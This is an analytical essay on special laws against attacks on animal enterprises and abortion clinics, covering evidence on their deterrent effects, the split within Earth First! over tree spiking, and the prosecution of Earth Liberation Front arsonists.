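Arson, assault and murder were crimes long before these campaigns began. But between 1992 and 2006 the United States passed three laws, and Britain one, that created special offences for attacks on animal businesses, laboratories or abortion clinics.

### From an attack to a statute

The targeted industry or profession often knows what law it wants before an attack, and the violence gives legislators a reason to pass it.

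The Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992 followed a decade of attacks on American laboratories and farms. The Justice and Agriculture departments' *AEPA Report to Congress August 1993* (1993) attributes the act to concern about what many people saw as rapid growth in animal-rights violence. The National Animal Interest Alliance, an animal-industry group that reprinted the report, says it actively helped get the act passed. The perception of rapid growth was probably out of date by 1992. In the database that the criminologist Jennifer Carson built for her dissertation, incidents by animal-rights and environmental radicals fell from 40 in 1989 to 11 in 1992. Congress ordered the official study of the problem in the same act that created the new offence, so the findings arrived a year after the law passed.

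The Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (FACE) was also proposed before the murder that helped it pass. States had been passing clinic-protection laws since 1985, when Wisconsin adopted the first, according to the Guttmacher Institute. In January 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that clinics could not use an 1871 civil-rights law against people who blockaded them. Supporters of abortion rights had a bill before the House by February, a month before Michael Griffin murdered David Gunn. The murder made the bill much harder to oppose, though 30 senators still voted against the final version in May 1994.

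Britain moved faster. In November 2004 the government introduced a bill on organised crime that included limits on protests outside people's homes. It then amended the bill to add offences protecting animal research, according to BioEd Online's *Britain clamps down animal activists tactics*. The bill became law on April 7, 2005.

American lobbyists wanted laws like Britain's, according to the same BioEd Online article, which quotes Mary Hanley of the National Association for Biomedical Research calling the 1992 act "really pretty antiquated". The Foundation for Biomedical Research had formed a coalition to press for a new act. In October 2005 a Senate committee heard about the New York Stock Exchange's last-minute refusal to list Huntingdon's parent company, an example of pressure that the old act seemed unable to stop. The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act became law 13 months later. The Senate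 passed it by unanimous consent and the House by a voice vote, so individual members' votes were not recorded. The contrast with FACE is probably because the lawful movement against abortion had many allies in Congress, while the lawful movement against animal research had very few.

### What the four laws punish

The table compares the laws as legislators first passed them. Penalties are the longest prison terms available.

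| | Animal Enterprise Protection Act (US, 1992) | FACE (US, 1994) | Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act (US, 2006) | Serious Organised Crime and Police Act, sections 145–146 (Britain, 2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Stealing, damaging or causing the loss of an animal enterprise's property, with economic damage above $10,000 | Force, threats of force or physical obstruction against patients or staff; damage to a clinic | Damage to the property of an animal enterprise or anyone connected with it; conduct that puts a person in reasonable fear of death or serious injury | A crime or civil wrong, or a threat of one, likely to make someone drop or refuse a contract; threats against people connected with animal research |
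| Intent | To disrupt the enterprise physically | To injure, intimidate or interfere with people because of reproductive health services | To damage or interfere with the enterprise's operations | To harm an animal research organisation, or to force a connected person to change their lawful conduct |
| Penalty | 1 year; 10 years for serious injury; life for a death | 6 months for a first peaceful blockade; 1 year for other first offences; 10 years for injury; life for a death | 1 year for the least serious cases; 20 years for serious injury or damage above $1 million; life for a death | 5 years |
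| Civil remedies | None, but courts can order restitution | Victims and attorneys general can sue | None, but courts can order restitution | None in these sections |
| Protection for speech | Excludes lawful disruption that follows the disclosure of information | Exempts constitutionally protected expression, including peaceful picketing | Same exemption as FACE; also excludes losses from lawful boycotts | No general exemption, but the chief prosecutor must approve each case |

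The first of these laws mainly protected property. *Public Law 102-346* (1992) covered farms, zoos, circuses and rodeos as well as laboratories, and it let courts make offenders pay for repeating a ruined experiment. It did not cover damage below $10,000, or frightening a researcher without damaging anything. Congress still gave the offence the heading "Animal enterprise terrorism", as the 1992 text in the Congressional Record shows, 14 years before the word "terrorism" appeared in the title of one of these acts. In June 2002 Congress extended the offence to damage below $10,000 and raised the maximum sentence for larger losses to three years (*U.S. Code*, 2002).

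FACE went further in one respect, because it made some peaceful conduct a federal crime. In the *Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act of 1994*, Congress gave its purpose as protecting public safety and health from "violent, threatening, obstructive and destructive conduct". Obstructive conduct includes sitting peacefully in front of a clinic door. Under the *U.S. Code*, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted because someone was obtaining or providing reproductive health services, or to intimidate people out of doing so. A second clause gives similar protection to people at places of worship.

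FACE is also the only one of the four that lets victims sue. A civil case requires less proof than a prosecution, and a judge can order protesters to stay away before they return. A clinic can claim $5,000 for each violation without showing what the blockade cost it. The clinic's lawyers can act even if local prosecutors won't.

### Making pressure on suppliers a crime

The 1992 act covered property used by the animal enterprise itself, but not that of secondary targets. British and American legislators closed this gap in different ways.

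Britain's *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* makes it an offence to do something intended or likely to make one person drop an obligation to another, if the aim is to harm an animal research organisation. The conduct must be a crime, or a civil wrong that causes a loss to the person under the obligation. For example, an activist commits the offence by slashing a courier firm's tyres so that it stops delivering to a cage supplier, if the activist intends to harm an animal research organisation. Neither the courier nor the cage supplier has to be such an organisation, so the offence can reach several steps down a supply chain. Sending the courier a polite letter asking it to drop the customer is not an offence under the Act, because the letter is neither a crime nor a civil wrong.

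The American act of 2006 instead widened the list of victims and the definition of damage. Under *Public Law 109–374* (2006), economic damage includes losses that follow from threats, vandalism or harassment against someone because of their dealings with an animal enterprise. A laboratory's loss counts if customers leave because someone vandalised their offices, but not if they leave after reading a lawful exposé. Losses that count can raise the maximum sentence. An activist who did $20,000 of damage to a customer's building would face up to five years, but if the damage led the customer to cancel a contract and the laboratory lost more than $1 million, the maximum would rise to 20 years.

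### The trial of the American Huntingdon campaigners

In March 2006, before the new act passed, a federal jury in Trenton, New Jersey, convicted six people and the American branch of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty of conspiring to violate the 1992 act. The jury also convicted some of them of stalking or of conspiring to harass people by telephone. The government's case rested largely on a website the defendants ran, which reported attacks with approval, published personal details of people connected with Huntingdon and urged supporters to act. Prosecutors did not claim that the defendants had carried out most of the vandalism themselves. The judge imposed sentences ranging from a year and a day to six years and ordered the defendants to pay about $1 million in restitution.

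The main issue on appeal was free speech. American law protects people who praise lawbreaking or recommend it in general terms. They lose that protection if they intend to cause immediate lawbreaking and are likely to succeed, or if they make a "true threat", a serious statement that someone will come to harm. In October 2009 a federal appeals court held that much of the website was protected, including its favorable reports of past crimes. But the defendants had also used the site to schedule mass disruption of companies' computers, which the court considered incitement. The court treated some messages about individuals as true threats because readers knew what had happened to earlier targets. It upheld all the convictions, though one of the three judges dissented in part. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2011.

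The verdict complicates the case for the 2006 act. Its supporters had argued that the 1992 act could not deal with secondary targeting, but eight months before the new act passed, prosecutors had used the 1992 act to convict the people best known for that tactic. Prosecutors still had some reason to want a clearer offence, because the 1992 act required them to prove a conspiracy to disrupt Huntingdon itself, and they relied on other statutes for much of what had happened to employees of other firms.

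### Whether clinic laws deterred attacks

Legislators expected tougher penalties to deter attackers, but a new law can also provoke them. Some activists may see it as a sign that their side is losing and that force is the only option left. William Pridemore and Joshua Freilich tested both possibilities in 2007. They expected laws to deter people who vandalised or harassed clinics but provoke the small number willing to commit arson or murder. The first group usually have jobs and reputations to protect.

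Researchers compared clinics in states with protective laws to clinics in states without them, using the clinics' own reports for 2000 and adjusting for other differences between the states. They found no significant effect in either direction on any type of crime they examined.

That result is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. *The Utility of Deterrence-Based Sanctions in the Prevention of Violence Against Abortion* (Bartholomew, 2012) points out that data from a single year could not show how attacks changed after a law passed, and that the study treated very different laws as the same. By then, FACE had applied nationwide for six years. The comparison could therefore measure only what a state law added to the federal one, which might be very little even if both kinds of law worked.

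Bartholomew used incidents from 1975 to 2008 so he could compare each state before and after it passed a law. He found signs of backlash but none of deterrence. In his first model, the expected number of attacks doubled under a state protection law and rose by 76% under the federal FACE Act. When he separated the laws by what they prohibited, state laws against violence or property damage had no clear effect. State laws against harassment and vandalism were associated with a 96% increase in those offences, and FACE with a 104% increase.

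There are good reasons to doubt these large effects. States may pass laws because attacks are rising, so part of the increase credited to a law may have led to it. FACE is a harder problem because it took effect in every state at once, and Bartholomew's published results include no separate control for national trends, though his models adjusted for states' abortion and rape rates. The period before FACE also includes the quiet 1970s, so the average after 1994 could be higher even if attacks fell as soon as the law passed. Minor offences are also badly undercounted. Bartholomew had 590 incidents of harassment and vandalism, while the National Abortion Federation had counted 4,899. If reporting improved over time, the increase would look larger than it was.

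Clinic surveys suggest that violence fell after FACE, rather than rising in a backlash. The Feminist Majority Foundation, which supports abortion rights, found that 52% of clinics experienced severe violence in 1994 and 20% in both 1999 and 2000. It counted blockades and stalking as severe violence, along with bombings and death threats. But 1994 was an exceptionally violent year, and the figures don't show how much of the decline, if any, was due to FACE rather than to the arrests and extra police protection of the same period.

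The surveys and Bartholomew's estimates do not directly contradict each other, because the surveys start at a peak and his data start almost twenty years earlier, but together they leave FACE's effect on violence uncertain. Enforcement may matter more than the law's text, because a law is unlikely to deter people if the local police don't know about it. Bartholomew cites a national police survey in which some departments did not know all the laws that applied to abortion protests.

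### How long until the next attack

Carson tested the federal laws against animal-rights and environmental attacks with a series hazard model. Most studies count incidents per month or year, which treats two fires on consecutive days the same as two fires three weeks apart. Carson recorded how many days passed after each incident before the next one. The average was 14. She then estimated the hazard, or chance at any given moment, of a new incident:

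hazard = baseline × exp(*β*₁ × law + *β*₂ × sources + *β*₃ × context)

"Law" equals 1 for incidents in the year after an act passed and 0 otherwise. "Sources" is the number of data sources covering the period, since better coverage makes attacks look more frequent. "Context" includes the time since the previous incident, whether recent attacks had succeeded in quick succession, and a steady upward or downward trend. The baseline hazard can take any shape. If exp(*β*₁) is 0.55, the law is associated with a 45% lower hazard.

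At a constant hazard, a 45% reduction would lengthen the average gap from 14 days to about 25:

14 / 0.55 ≈ 25

That is the difference between roughly 26 incidents a year and 14. The table compares her hazard estimates with her results from counting incidents by month or quarter.

| Law | Hazard of another incident | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-spiking clause (1988) | About 10% lower per month | Animal-rights incidents up by almost 68% |
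| Animal Enterprise Protection Act (1992) | 60% lower for terrorist incidents; no clear change overall | Up 3% by month; damaging incidents up 13% by quarter |
| Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act (2006) | 45% lower overall; 46% lower for animal-rights incidents; 36% lower for damaging ones | No clear change |

Carson considers the hazard results more reliable, because the count results changed with the unit of time she chose. She also suggests that a law might make attacks more frequent while lengthening the gaps between them, which is close to impossible over a single period because longer gaps mean fewer attacks. The two methods, however, covered different periods. The hazard model measured each law's effect for one year, while most of the count models assumed a permanent change. For the 1992 act, the count models therefore included the surge in eco-sabotage of the late 1990s, which had other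 causes.

When Carson revised the analysis in 2014, adding a fourth law, the estimated effect of the 1992 act was no longer significant for any type of incident. The estimated effects of the 2006 act grew slightly, to a 47% lower hazard overall and a 52% lower hazard for animal-rights incidents.

Most of the decline came before the 2006 act. Animal-rights incidents fell from 45 in 2005 to 13 in 2006, and the president signed the act only five weeks before the end of that year. Incidents then rose to 17 in 2007, while the total for both movements went from 28 to 29. The model found a reduction because it compared the number of attacks in 2007 with the number it predicted, which was much higher. Its trend term rose steadily over the whole period from 1970, although attacks had been falling since 2001. Carson later tested for a curved trend and found none that was statistically significant,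 but a curve fitted to almost forty years of data could still miss a sharp fall near the end. The Huntingdon campaigners were also tried and sentenced in 2006, so the imprisonment of prominent activists explains a quiet period at least as well as the new penalties do.

Deterrence has more support when government action is measured more broadly. In a later study, Carson and Dugan tested whether many kinds of federal action helped to predict later incidents, and found that incidents declined when the government made them riskier to commit. This fits older research on ordinary crime, which has generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. It also fits Carson's interviews with activists, many of whom feared that an arrest record would keep them out of a job or medical school. One, however, was unsure whether a particular law had made any difference: "I'm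 not sure that piece of legislation, but laws."

### Whether the laws were needed

Critics of all four laws argue that the serious acts the laws cover were already crimes. The enforcement record partly supports this argument. A scientist who had been a target wrote in NAIA's *The Animal Enterprise Protection Act* that prosecutors had left the 1992 act largely unused. In 2009 a British court sentenced leaders of the Huntingdon campaign to up to 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail, an older offence with a longer maximum sentence than either of the new offences.

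Supporters reply that older laws treat each act separately and so don't account for the effect of a campaign. One broken window is a minor offence, but fifty people who each break a window at a different supplier can close a laboratory. PharmaTimes' *New measures to curb animal extremists* reports that when the British offences came into force, Home Office minister Paul Goggins defended them by distinguishing lawful campaigning from intimidation and violence. Federal laws also allow national investigators to follow a campaign across state lines.

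This argument is most convincing for FACE. The Supreme Court had just closed one route into federal court, and trespass fines did little to stop protesters willing to be arrested repeatedly. It is weaker for the 2006 act, because prosecutors had already convicted the main American campaigners.

### Whether the laws chill protest

The second objection is that broad wording frightens people who have done nothing violent. According to Carson, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Congress that the 2006 bill would criminalise demonstrations, leafleting, undercover investigations and boycotts. It also warned that the new offence would make it easier to wiretap animal-rights groups. After Congress added an exemption for protected expression and excluded lawful boycotts from the definition of damage, the ACLU dropped its opposition but still asked for changes.

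In Britain, Animal Aid (2005) and other groups sent briefings to the House of Lords and won amendments that reduced the risk to peaceful protest. Newton, a lawyer, still objects in *Off balance* that section 145 can turn a minor offence, or an act that had only been grounds for a lawsuit, into a crime that usually leads to prison. PharmaTimes lists libel among the acts the section covers, so an inaccurate leaflet could in principle be a crime if its author meant to harm a laboratory.

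In 2008 a court jailed Sean Kirtley for four and a half years for coordinating a small group's campaign against Sequani, a research company in Herefordshire. The Register (2008) describes the case as reportedly the first contested trial under the act. The investigation involved 120 officers at one point, and critics put its cost at £4 million or more. The jury acquitted four of the six defendants, and the Court of Appeal quashed Kirtley's conviction in 2009.

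American courts have mostly upheld the laws while limiting how prosecutors use them. Opponents of abortion believe FACE violates their free-speech rights, according to MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia, but federal appeals courts have held that it regulates conduct. In 2010 a judge dismissed charges under the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act against four people who had protested at the homes of researchers in California, because the indictment did not specify what each of them had done. Other activists argued that the act had made them afraid to protest. An appeals court rejected their case in 2014 because it did not think they faced a real risk of prosecution. In 2017 another appeals court upheld the act in a case about mink released from a fur farm.

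These rulings protect people who end up in court, but fear can deter people from lawful protest long before that. One activist, who mainly handed out vegan literature, told Carson that the FBI had visited twice to ask questions. Nothing ties those visits to any of these laws, and they suggest that investigations may frighten lawful campaigners more than the wording of a statute does. No one has measured how many protests the laws prevented.

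### FACE since January 2025

After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, the Biden administration used FACE more often, mainly against people who had blockaded clinics. It also charged activists who had vandalised anti-abortion pregnancy centres, which the law also protects. In several blockade cases prosecutors added a charge of conspiracy against rights, a civil-rights offence that exposed protesters facing six months under FACE alone to as much as ten years in prison. One organiser received almost five years. Opponents of abortion saw this as proof that the government was applying the law unfairly.

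President Trump pardoned 23 of these activists in January 2025, days after returning to office. The Justice Department then told prosecutors to bring abortion-related FACE cases only in extraordinary circumstances or in cases with serious aggravating factors, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. It also dropped three civil cases. A jury had convicted Paul Vaughn over a blockade in Tennessee before Trump pardoned him. In July 2026, Vaughn said he would receive a settlement from the department, according to *Pro-life activist convicted of blocking abortion clinic receives DOJ settlement* (Jensen, 2026).

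Some Republicans want to repeal FACE, and the House Judiciary Committee approved a bill to do so in June 2025, but the law was still in force in October 2026. In September 2025 the administration put it to a new use, suing pro-Palestinian groups and protesters under the clause that protects places of worship. A federal judge in New Jersey, Katharine Hayden, dismissed the claims because the government had not adequately alleged a violation, but gave it 30 days to amend them, according to Singh (2026), in *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law against*. Within two years, with no change to the law's text, the main defendants in federal FACE cases had gone from opponents of abortion to protesters with no connection to abortion.

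The National Abortion Federation reported increases in arsons and blockades for 2025, when prosecutors had largely stopped charging people for blockades under federal law. Arson remained a priority under the new policy, so the blockade figure is more relevant. There were five more blockades than in 2024, which is consistent with FACE having deterred them, but the increase is too small to establish this. Some state laws still apply, including those of New York and California, which copied FACE's wording. A clinic's protection therefore depends much more on its state than it did before.

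## Eco-sabotage, police campaigns and splits within the environmental movement

Congress made tree spiking a federal crime in 1988, four years before it passed its first law to protect laboratories. Tree spiking means driving metal spikes into trees to make them dangerous to saw. Its best-known advocates belonged to Earth First!, founded in 1980 by Dave Foreman, a former Wilderness Society lobbyist. The group had no official membership, dues or bylaws, according to the Los Angeles Times article *She May Be Broken, but She Remains Unbowed*. Anyone could spike a tree in its name, and nobody had the authority to stop them.

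### The injury at Cloverdale

In May 1987, a spike shattered a saw blade at a mill in Cloverdale, California, injuring George Alexander and nearly decapitating him. The mill's owner, Louisiana-Pacific, blamed Earth First! for the spike. According to a history published by the IWW, a radical union with members in both the mills and Earth First!, nobody knows for sure who drove the spike, and Earth First! had never used the tactic in that region. The union was not neutral, but no court ever contradicted its account.

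The injury put off at least one likely recruit. Carson and colleagues report that Judi Bari, a carpenter and union organiser, was just becoming interested in Earth First! and later said the news "kind of backed me off".

The U.S. Code (2023) makes it a crime to use a hazardous device on federal or Indian land to obstruct logging or break the drug laws. Congress created the offence in a drugs bill that became law on November 18, 1988 (U.S. Code, 2023). The offence does not cover spikes on a timber company's own land.

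The clause probably did little to stop sabotage. Carson (2014), in *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups*, estimated that the hazard of another environmental attack was 15% lower after the clause passed, but that the hazard of animal-rights attacks was higher. The clause did not apply to animal research, so something else probably explains that rise and may also explain the fall in environmental attacks. Most of the spiking that Carson and colleagues recorded came after Alexander's injury.

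### Bari's renunciation

By 1990 Bari was organising Redwood Summer, a season of mass protests against the logging of California's old redwoods. In March she shared a platform at the University of Oregon with Gene Lawhorn, a mill worker who sympathised with environmentalists. Lawhorn wrote in Earth First! Journal (1990) that he had been working near a saw when it hit a spike and threw metal fragments all around him. He told the activists that spiking endangered workers, discredited everyone who cared about the environment and gave the timber companies propaganda. He wanted them to stop spiking and renounce it publicly. About 20 activists discussed this with him afterwards and agreed.

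Northern California Earth First! (1990) renounced tree spiking in its area on April 11, outside a Louisiana-Pacific mill. Bari signed the statement with the musician Darryl Cherney, the Earth First! co-founder Mike Roselle and several others. They described loggers and mill workers as neighbours who should be their allies, and accused the companies of being willing to mill a spiked log and enjoy the bad publicity for Earth First! if it hurt someone. Cherney also had a tactical reason. After a congressional aide joked to him that the spiking story was the only thing the timber industry knew how to recycle, he wanted to take that story away from the industry.

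The renunciation was narrower than many outsiders wanted. The activists did not condemn earlier spikings, and Cherney said they might reconsider if the forests' situation got worse. They would keep selling a sabotage manual, with a disclaimer, and would still neither condemn nor condone sabotaging machinery. In notes for a matching press conference in Oregon, speakers were told to say "renounce", not "denounce". This wording made the decision easier for other activists to accept, but also gave opponents plenty to quote.

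### The split in Earth First!

Paul Watson, the founder of the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, attacked the decision in the *Earth First! Journal* that September. He argued that spiking was cheap, saved trees and did not injure people, though the last claim was hard to defend three years after Cloverdale. He also denied that the activists at the Oregon conference had been unanimous. He objected more deeply to the alliance with timber workers, writing, "I do not believe in loggers, I believe in trees."

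Foreman and his wife, Nancy Morton, announced in the same issue that they were leaving. Their letter hardly mentions tactics, although the Los Angeles Times later reported that Foreman had split with the northern Californians over the renunciation and a pledge of nonviolence. The couple wanted a wilderness group and thought Earth First! was turning into a left-wing social justice movement. Bari answered that nobody could protect wilderness for long in a society that was destroying the rest of the planet. This disagreement was years old and would probably have divided the group even without tree spiking.

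Police pressure made the division worse. Foreman and four others had been facing charges of conspiring to sabotage power plants, and the defendants said an FBI agent had instigated the case. Foreman and Morton wrote that pressure from the FBI had hastened the split. The journal's staff, who also resigned, complained that the bureau had added strain to their work. The sociologist Bill Devall described activists at gatherings wondering whether a newcomer was an agent.

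Few other Earth First! groups followed Bari's in renouncing tree spiking. In *The Secret History of Tree Spiking*, Bari (1993) counted two groups in Oregon and a handful of individuals, and said that the rest of Earth First! still endorsed spiking.

### Whether repudiation protected anyone

Opponents' claims about Earth First! changed little after the renunciation. Someone distributed forged press releases, with the group's logo, that called for violence and tree spiking. Reporters treated the releases as genuine even though one misspelled Cherney's first name, according to an interview published by the IWW.

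In May 1990, a bomb exploded under Bari's car seat in Oakland, shattering her pelvis and injuring Cherney. The Oakland police and the FBI arrested the two and accused them of transporting the bomb. Prosecutors never charged them, because the physical evidence suggested that the bomber had meant to hurt the driver. Bari died of cancer in 1997. In 2002, a federal jury awarded her estate and Cherney $4.4 million for violations of their constitutional rights.

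The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Sierra Club and several other mainstream organisations withdrew their support from Redwood Summer as tension grew between loggers and environmentalists. A critic quoted in another history from the IWW said the arrests had also tainted Forests Forever, a California ballot measure to restrict logging. The measure lost that November with about 48% of the vote. The vote was close enough that the arrests could have changed the result, but so could the timber industry's advertising or the weak economy.

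Bari's approach helped recruitment, or at least did not prevent it. Large crowds are easier to attract when newcomers don't expect to be blamed for a mill worker's injury. About 2,000 people came to a Redwood Summer rally in Fort Bragg, and in September 1996 police arrested more than 1,000 marchers protesting against logging in the Headwaters Forest.

Anti-abortion groups divided more sharply after David Gunn's murder in 1993. The National Right to Life Committee, the largest lawful organisation, condemned the killing, while Paul Hill, who later murdered John Britton, circulated a statement calling it justifiable. Operation Rescue, which organised clinic blockades, split over the issue, and activists who refused to reject violence formed a separate group. The clinic-protection law of 1994 applied even to peaceful blockaders who condemned murder. But the wider movement kept its allies in Congress,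 and in Gallup polls the share of Americans calling themselves "pro-life" rose from 33% in 1995 to 51% in early May 2009, just before George Tiller's murder. The movement had the support of millions of churchgoers, so it could plausibly present the killers as outsiders. Earth First! could less plausibly do the same with tree spikers, because it was small and its own journal had printed arguments for spiking.

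Among animal-protection groups, the Humane Society of the United States condemned arson and offered a reward in 2008 after firebombs damaged California researchers' property. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) had given $1,500 to the Earth Liberation Front's press office in 2001. At a Senate hearing in 2005, a food-industry campaigner accused both organisations of links to extremists. The Humane Society's condemnation of violence did not prevent this accusation, but it gave the society a much better answer to it.

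### The scale of the Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front defined its attacks so that it could never be responsible for an injury. Beck quotes a statement from its press office saying that any attack causing injury would not count as one of the Front's, regardless of who carried it out or why. The Front's messages still became more threatening. In one from 2002, it wrote that members would no longer hesitate to "pick up the gun".

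Beck tried to estimate how many cells were behind the 84 incidents on his list. He treated the first attack within about 100 miles of a city as the work of a new cell, which gave 39. He added four for later bursts of attacks in places that already had one, and up to seven more for attacks that followed a gap of over two years:

39 + 4 = 43, and 43 + 7 = 50

Beck concluded that between 40 and 50 cells had been active between 1998 and 2005. His method depends on the assumption that cells seldom travelled. Prosecutors later showed that one cell based in Eugene, Oregon, had attacked sites in five western states, so he probably counted that cell several times. He could also only guess that a cell had three members on average, so his estimate is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

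Conviction records suggest that a few people committed a large share of the offences. *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks*, a START study (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013), found that seven of the 59 convicted offenders accounted for 65 of the 147 offences, or 44%. Police made an arrest in about a third of the attacks, so nobody knows whether the offenders who weren't caught were as prolific.

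The choice of targets also affected how the public might see these fires. In the START data, 41% of the Front's targets were private homes, usually new or unfinished, 24% were car and truck dealerships, and only 8% were timber companies. People could connect a fire at a logging firm to a dispute about forests, but a family waiting for their house to be finished could easily feel that the arsonists were attacking them.

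### How officials adopted the word "ecoterrorism"

Ron Arnold, an advocate for logging and mining interests, popularised the word "ecoterrorism" in a 1983 article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, using it to mean sabotage by environmentalists. In June 1998, four months before the Vail fire, a House subcommittee held a hearing on "ecoterrorism" at which Arnold testified.

Companies had a practical interest in the terrorism label. Fur producers and biomedical companies had lost millions of dollars to the activists' attacks and protests, and The Intercept (2019) reports that the companies had long pressed legislators and federal prosecutors to act. The industries pushed for new legislation after September 11, 2001, when the government was giving terrorism far more attention and money.

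In February 2002, James Jarboe of the FBI gave Congress a formal definition of ecoterrorism. As Carson and colleagues quote it, the definition included criminal violence against "innocent victims or property" by an environmental group with political aims. Because it covered property, arson at an empty building qualified. Jarboe said environmental and animal-rights extremists had committed more than 600 crimes since 1996 and caused over $40 million of damage.

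At the Senate hearing in May 2005, the FBI's John Lewis named the Earth Liberation Front, the Animal Liberation Front and the Huntingdon campaign among the most serious domestic terrorist threats. *Countering Ecoterrorism in the United States* (Deshpande and Ernst, 2012) reports that Senator James Inhofe put the damage at more than $110 million over roughly ten years. Police forces seem to have agreed with the FBI. In a 2008 survey that Carson and colleagues cite, about three-quarters of state police agencies said such groups were present in their state and a major threat, second only to jihadists.

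Whether this ranking made sense depends on the measure. The saboteurs ranked high by number of attacks or cost of damage, but far below anti-government extremists by deaths. One such extremist had killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Officials rarely said which measure they were using. A ranking by deaths alone would also be flawed, because it would ignore the risk that people who repeatedly burn buildings will eventually kill a firefighter or a caretaker.

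The fires were real, but Michael Loadenthal points out in the Fletcher Security Review interview that the warnings continued after attacks had declined. In 2008 an FBI agent was still calling ecoterrorists a "number one threat", although incidents had fallen by about four-fifths from their peak. Loadenthal explains this by arguing that the state protects capital and treats threats to capital as threats to itself. A less sweeping explanation is that agencies seldom volunteer to shrink programmes they have built up, and that the threatened industries had good access to legislators.

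### Operation Backfire and the terrorism enhancement

The FBI's main investigation, Operation Backfire, targeted the cell from Eugene, whose members called themselves the Family. The Family's attacks from 1996 through 2001 had caused more than $40 million of damage. The investigation took nine years, including the inquiries that preceded it, according to EBSCO. Prosecutors indicted 11 people at first and had indicted 17 by 2010.

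The FBI made its breakthrough when Jacob Ferguson, a member of the cell who had taken part in many of the fires, agreed to help and secretly recorded his former friends. Agents made the first arrests in December 2005, and several suspects then informed on others in exchange for shorter sentences.

In 2007 Judge Ann Aiken sentenced ten of them to between 37 months and 13 years. The main dispute was over the terrorism enhancement, a rule in the federal sentencing guidelines. The guidelines give each crime an offence level and each defendant a criminal-history category from I, for people with little or no record, to VI. The enhancement adds 12 levels, with a minimum of 32, and moves even a first offender to category VI. For an arson at level 20, the recommended sentence for someone with no record changes as follows:

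- Without the enhancement (level 20, category I), 33 to 41 months
- With the enhancement (level 32, category VI), 210 to 262 months

To get this increase, prosecutors had to show that a defendant meant to influence the government by intimidation or to retaliate against it. Aiken considered the fires one by one and applied the increase to some defendants but not others. Plea agreements kept the sentences well below what the rule would otherwise have recommended.

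Defence lawyers objected that the terrorism label put people who had never injured anyone in the same category as mass murderers. Prosecutors replied that Congress had listed arson of government property among the crimes that could count as terrorism. Both were right about the law, and the objection is to the law itself, which does not distinguish between burning an empty ranger station and trying to kill the rangers. Courts still apply the terrorism sentencing enhancement to saboteurs. In 2021 a judge used it when sentencing Jessica Reznicek to eight years in prison for damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline.

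### Whether prosecution ended the arsons

The arrests came too late to have started the decline. The Family had stopped its attacks four years earlier, and incidents on Beck's list had already fallen from 23 in 2001 to eight in 2005. Beck, who published in 2007, doubted that law enforcement had caused the decline. The indictments covered only a minority of the attacks, and he thought a nine-year investigation was too slow to deter anyone.

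The START figures give more support to the view that the police campaign reduced attacks. They cover arsons and bombings by both movements, which peaked at 28 in 2003. The number declined slowly for two years, dropped sharply in 2006, right after the arrests, and stayed fairly low until 2010. There may therefore have been two declines with different causes, and Operation Backfire is a plausible cause of the second. But the American Huntingdon campaigners were also tried in 2006, so it is hard to credit either case alone with the drop.

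Informers may have mattered more than prison sentences. In the START data, every repeat offender whose route into a cell is known had joined through a personal contact. Groups that recruit only friends are vulnerable when one of those friends secretly records the others. Harsh sentences had a less obvious effect. In June 2001 an Oregon court gave Jeffrey Luers almost 23 years, later cut to ten, for burning three vehicles at a car dealership in Eugene. While he was awaiting trial, members of the Family had burned many more vehicles at the same dealership.

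Beck himself favored a life-cycle explanation, in which political violence becomes less purposeful as it burns out. Well-planned attacks aimed at major damage made up two-thirds of incidents in 1998 and 1999 but only one of the eight in 2005. More of the later targets were private houses and cars, which Beck saw as the work of frustrated people striking at anything they disliked. But the Family had carried out many of the big early fires, so once it stopped, the average attack would have become smaller even if nobody else had changed.

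He also suggested that journalists had become more critical of the saboteurs after September 11, that the national focus on terrorism and war had deterred potential saboteurs by encouraging people to conform, and that radicals had turned to protesting against war. These effects must have been slow, because 47 of the 84 incidents he studied came after that date.

Another possibility is that saboteurs switched to lesser crimes. Loadenthal says that illegal actions were still routine at the end of 2017, but most of his examples are animal rescues and wrecked hunting hides in Europe, so they are not evidence that American arsonists changed their methods. Safer-Lichtenstein (2017), in *An Explicit Consideration of Unintended Consequences from Counterterrorism Policy*, found no rise in less serious offences after government action, and after several of the actions those offences declined as well.

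Yang and Jen (2017), in *An Evaluation of Displacement and Diffusion Effects on Eco-Terrorist Activities*, tested whether Operation Backfire had pushed attacks into neighbouring areas. One of their tools was the weighted displacement quotient. It compares attacks in the targeted area (*A*), a surrounding zone (*B*) and a control area (*C*), before and after the police act:

(*B*/*C* after − *B*/*C* before) / (*A*/*C* after − *A*/*C* before)

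If attacks fall from 20 to 10 in the targeted area and from 10 to 7 in the surrounding zone, while the control area stays at 100, the quotient is (0.07 − 0.10) / (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.3. When attacks in the targeted area have fallen, a positive quotient means that the surrounding zone also improved, and a negative quotient means that attacks moved there. Yang and Jen found improvement nearby and no displacement. This is good evidence that the arrests did not simply move the attacks elsewhere, but weaker evidence that they caused the improvement, since burnout across the region could produce the same result.

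The evidence suggests that the arrests helped keep a fading campaign from reviving. A longer investigation of the saboteurs who were never caught might change that judgement, because nobody knows why they stopped.

### Investigations of lawful groups

In autumn 2001 Representative Scott McInnis, who chaired a House subcommittee on forests, wrote to several mainstream environmental organisations, none of which had committed arson, and asked them to disavow ecoterrorism publicly. The request resembled the earlier attempts to link environmentalists with Kaczynski, but McInnis could summon the organisations to a hearing.

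The best evidence on the FBI's conduct comes from the Justice Department's inspector general, who in 2010 reviewed its investigations of several advocacy groups, including Greenpeace and PETA. He did not find that the bureau had chosen the groups because of their opinions, but he found that agents had opened some investigations on weak grounds and kept some open too long. In the Greenpeace case, they had little or no basis for suspecting a federal crime. Agents had also classified possible trespassing and vandalism as terrorism, which put some activists' names on a watch list.

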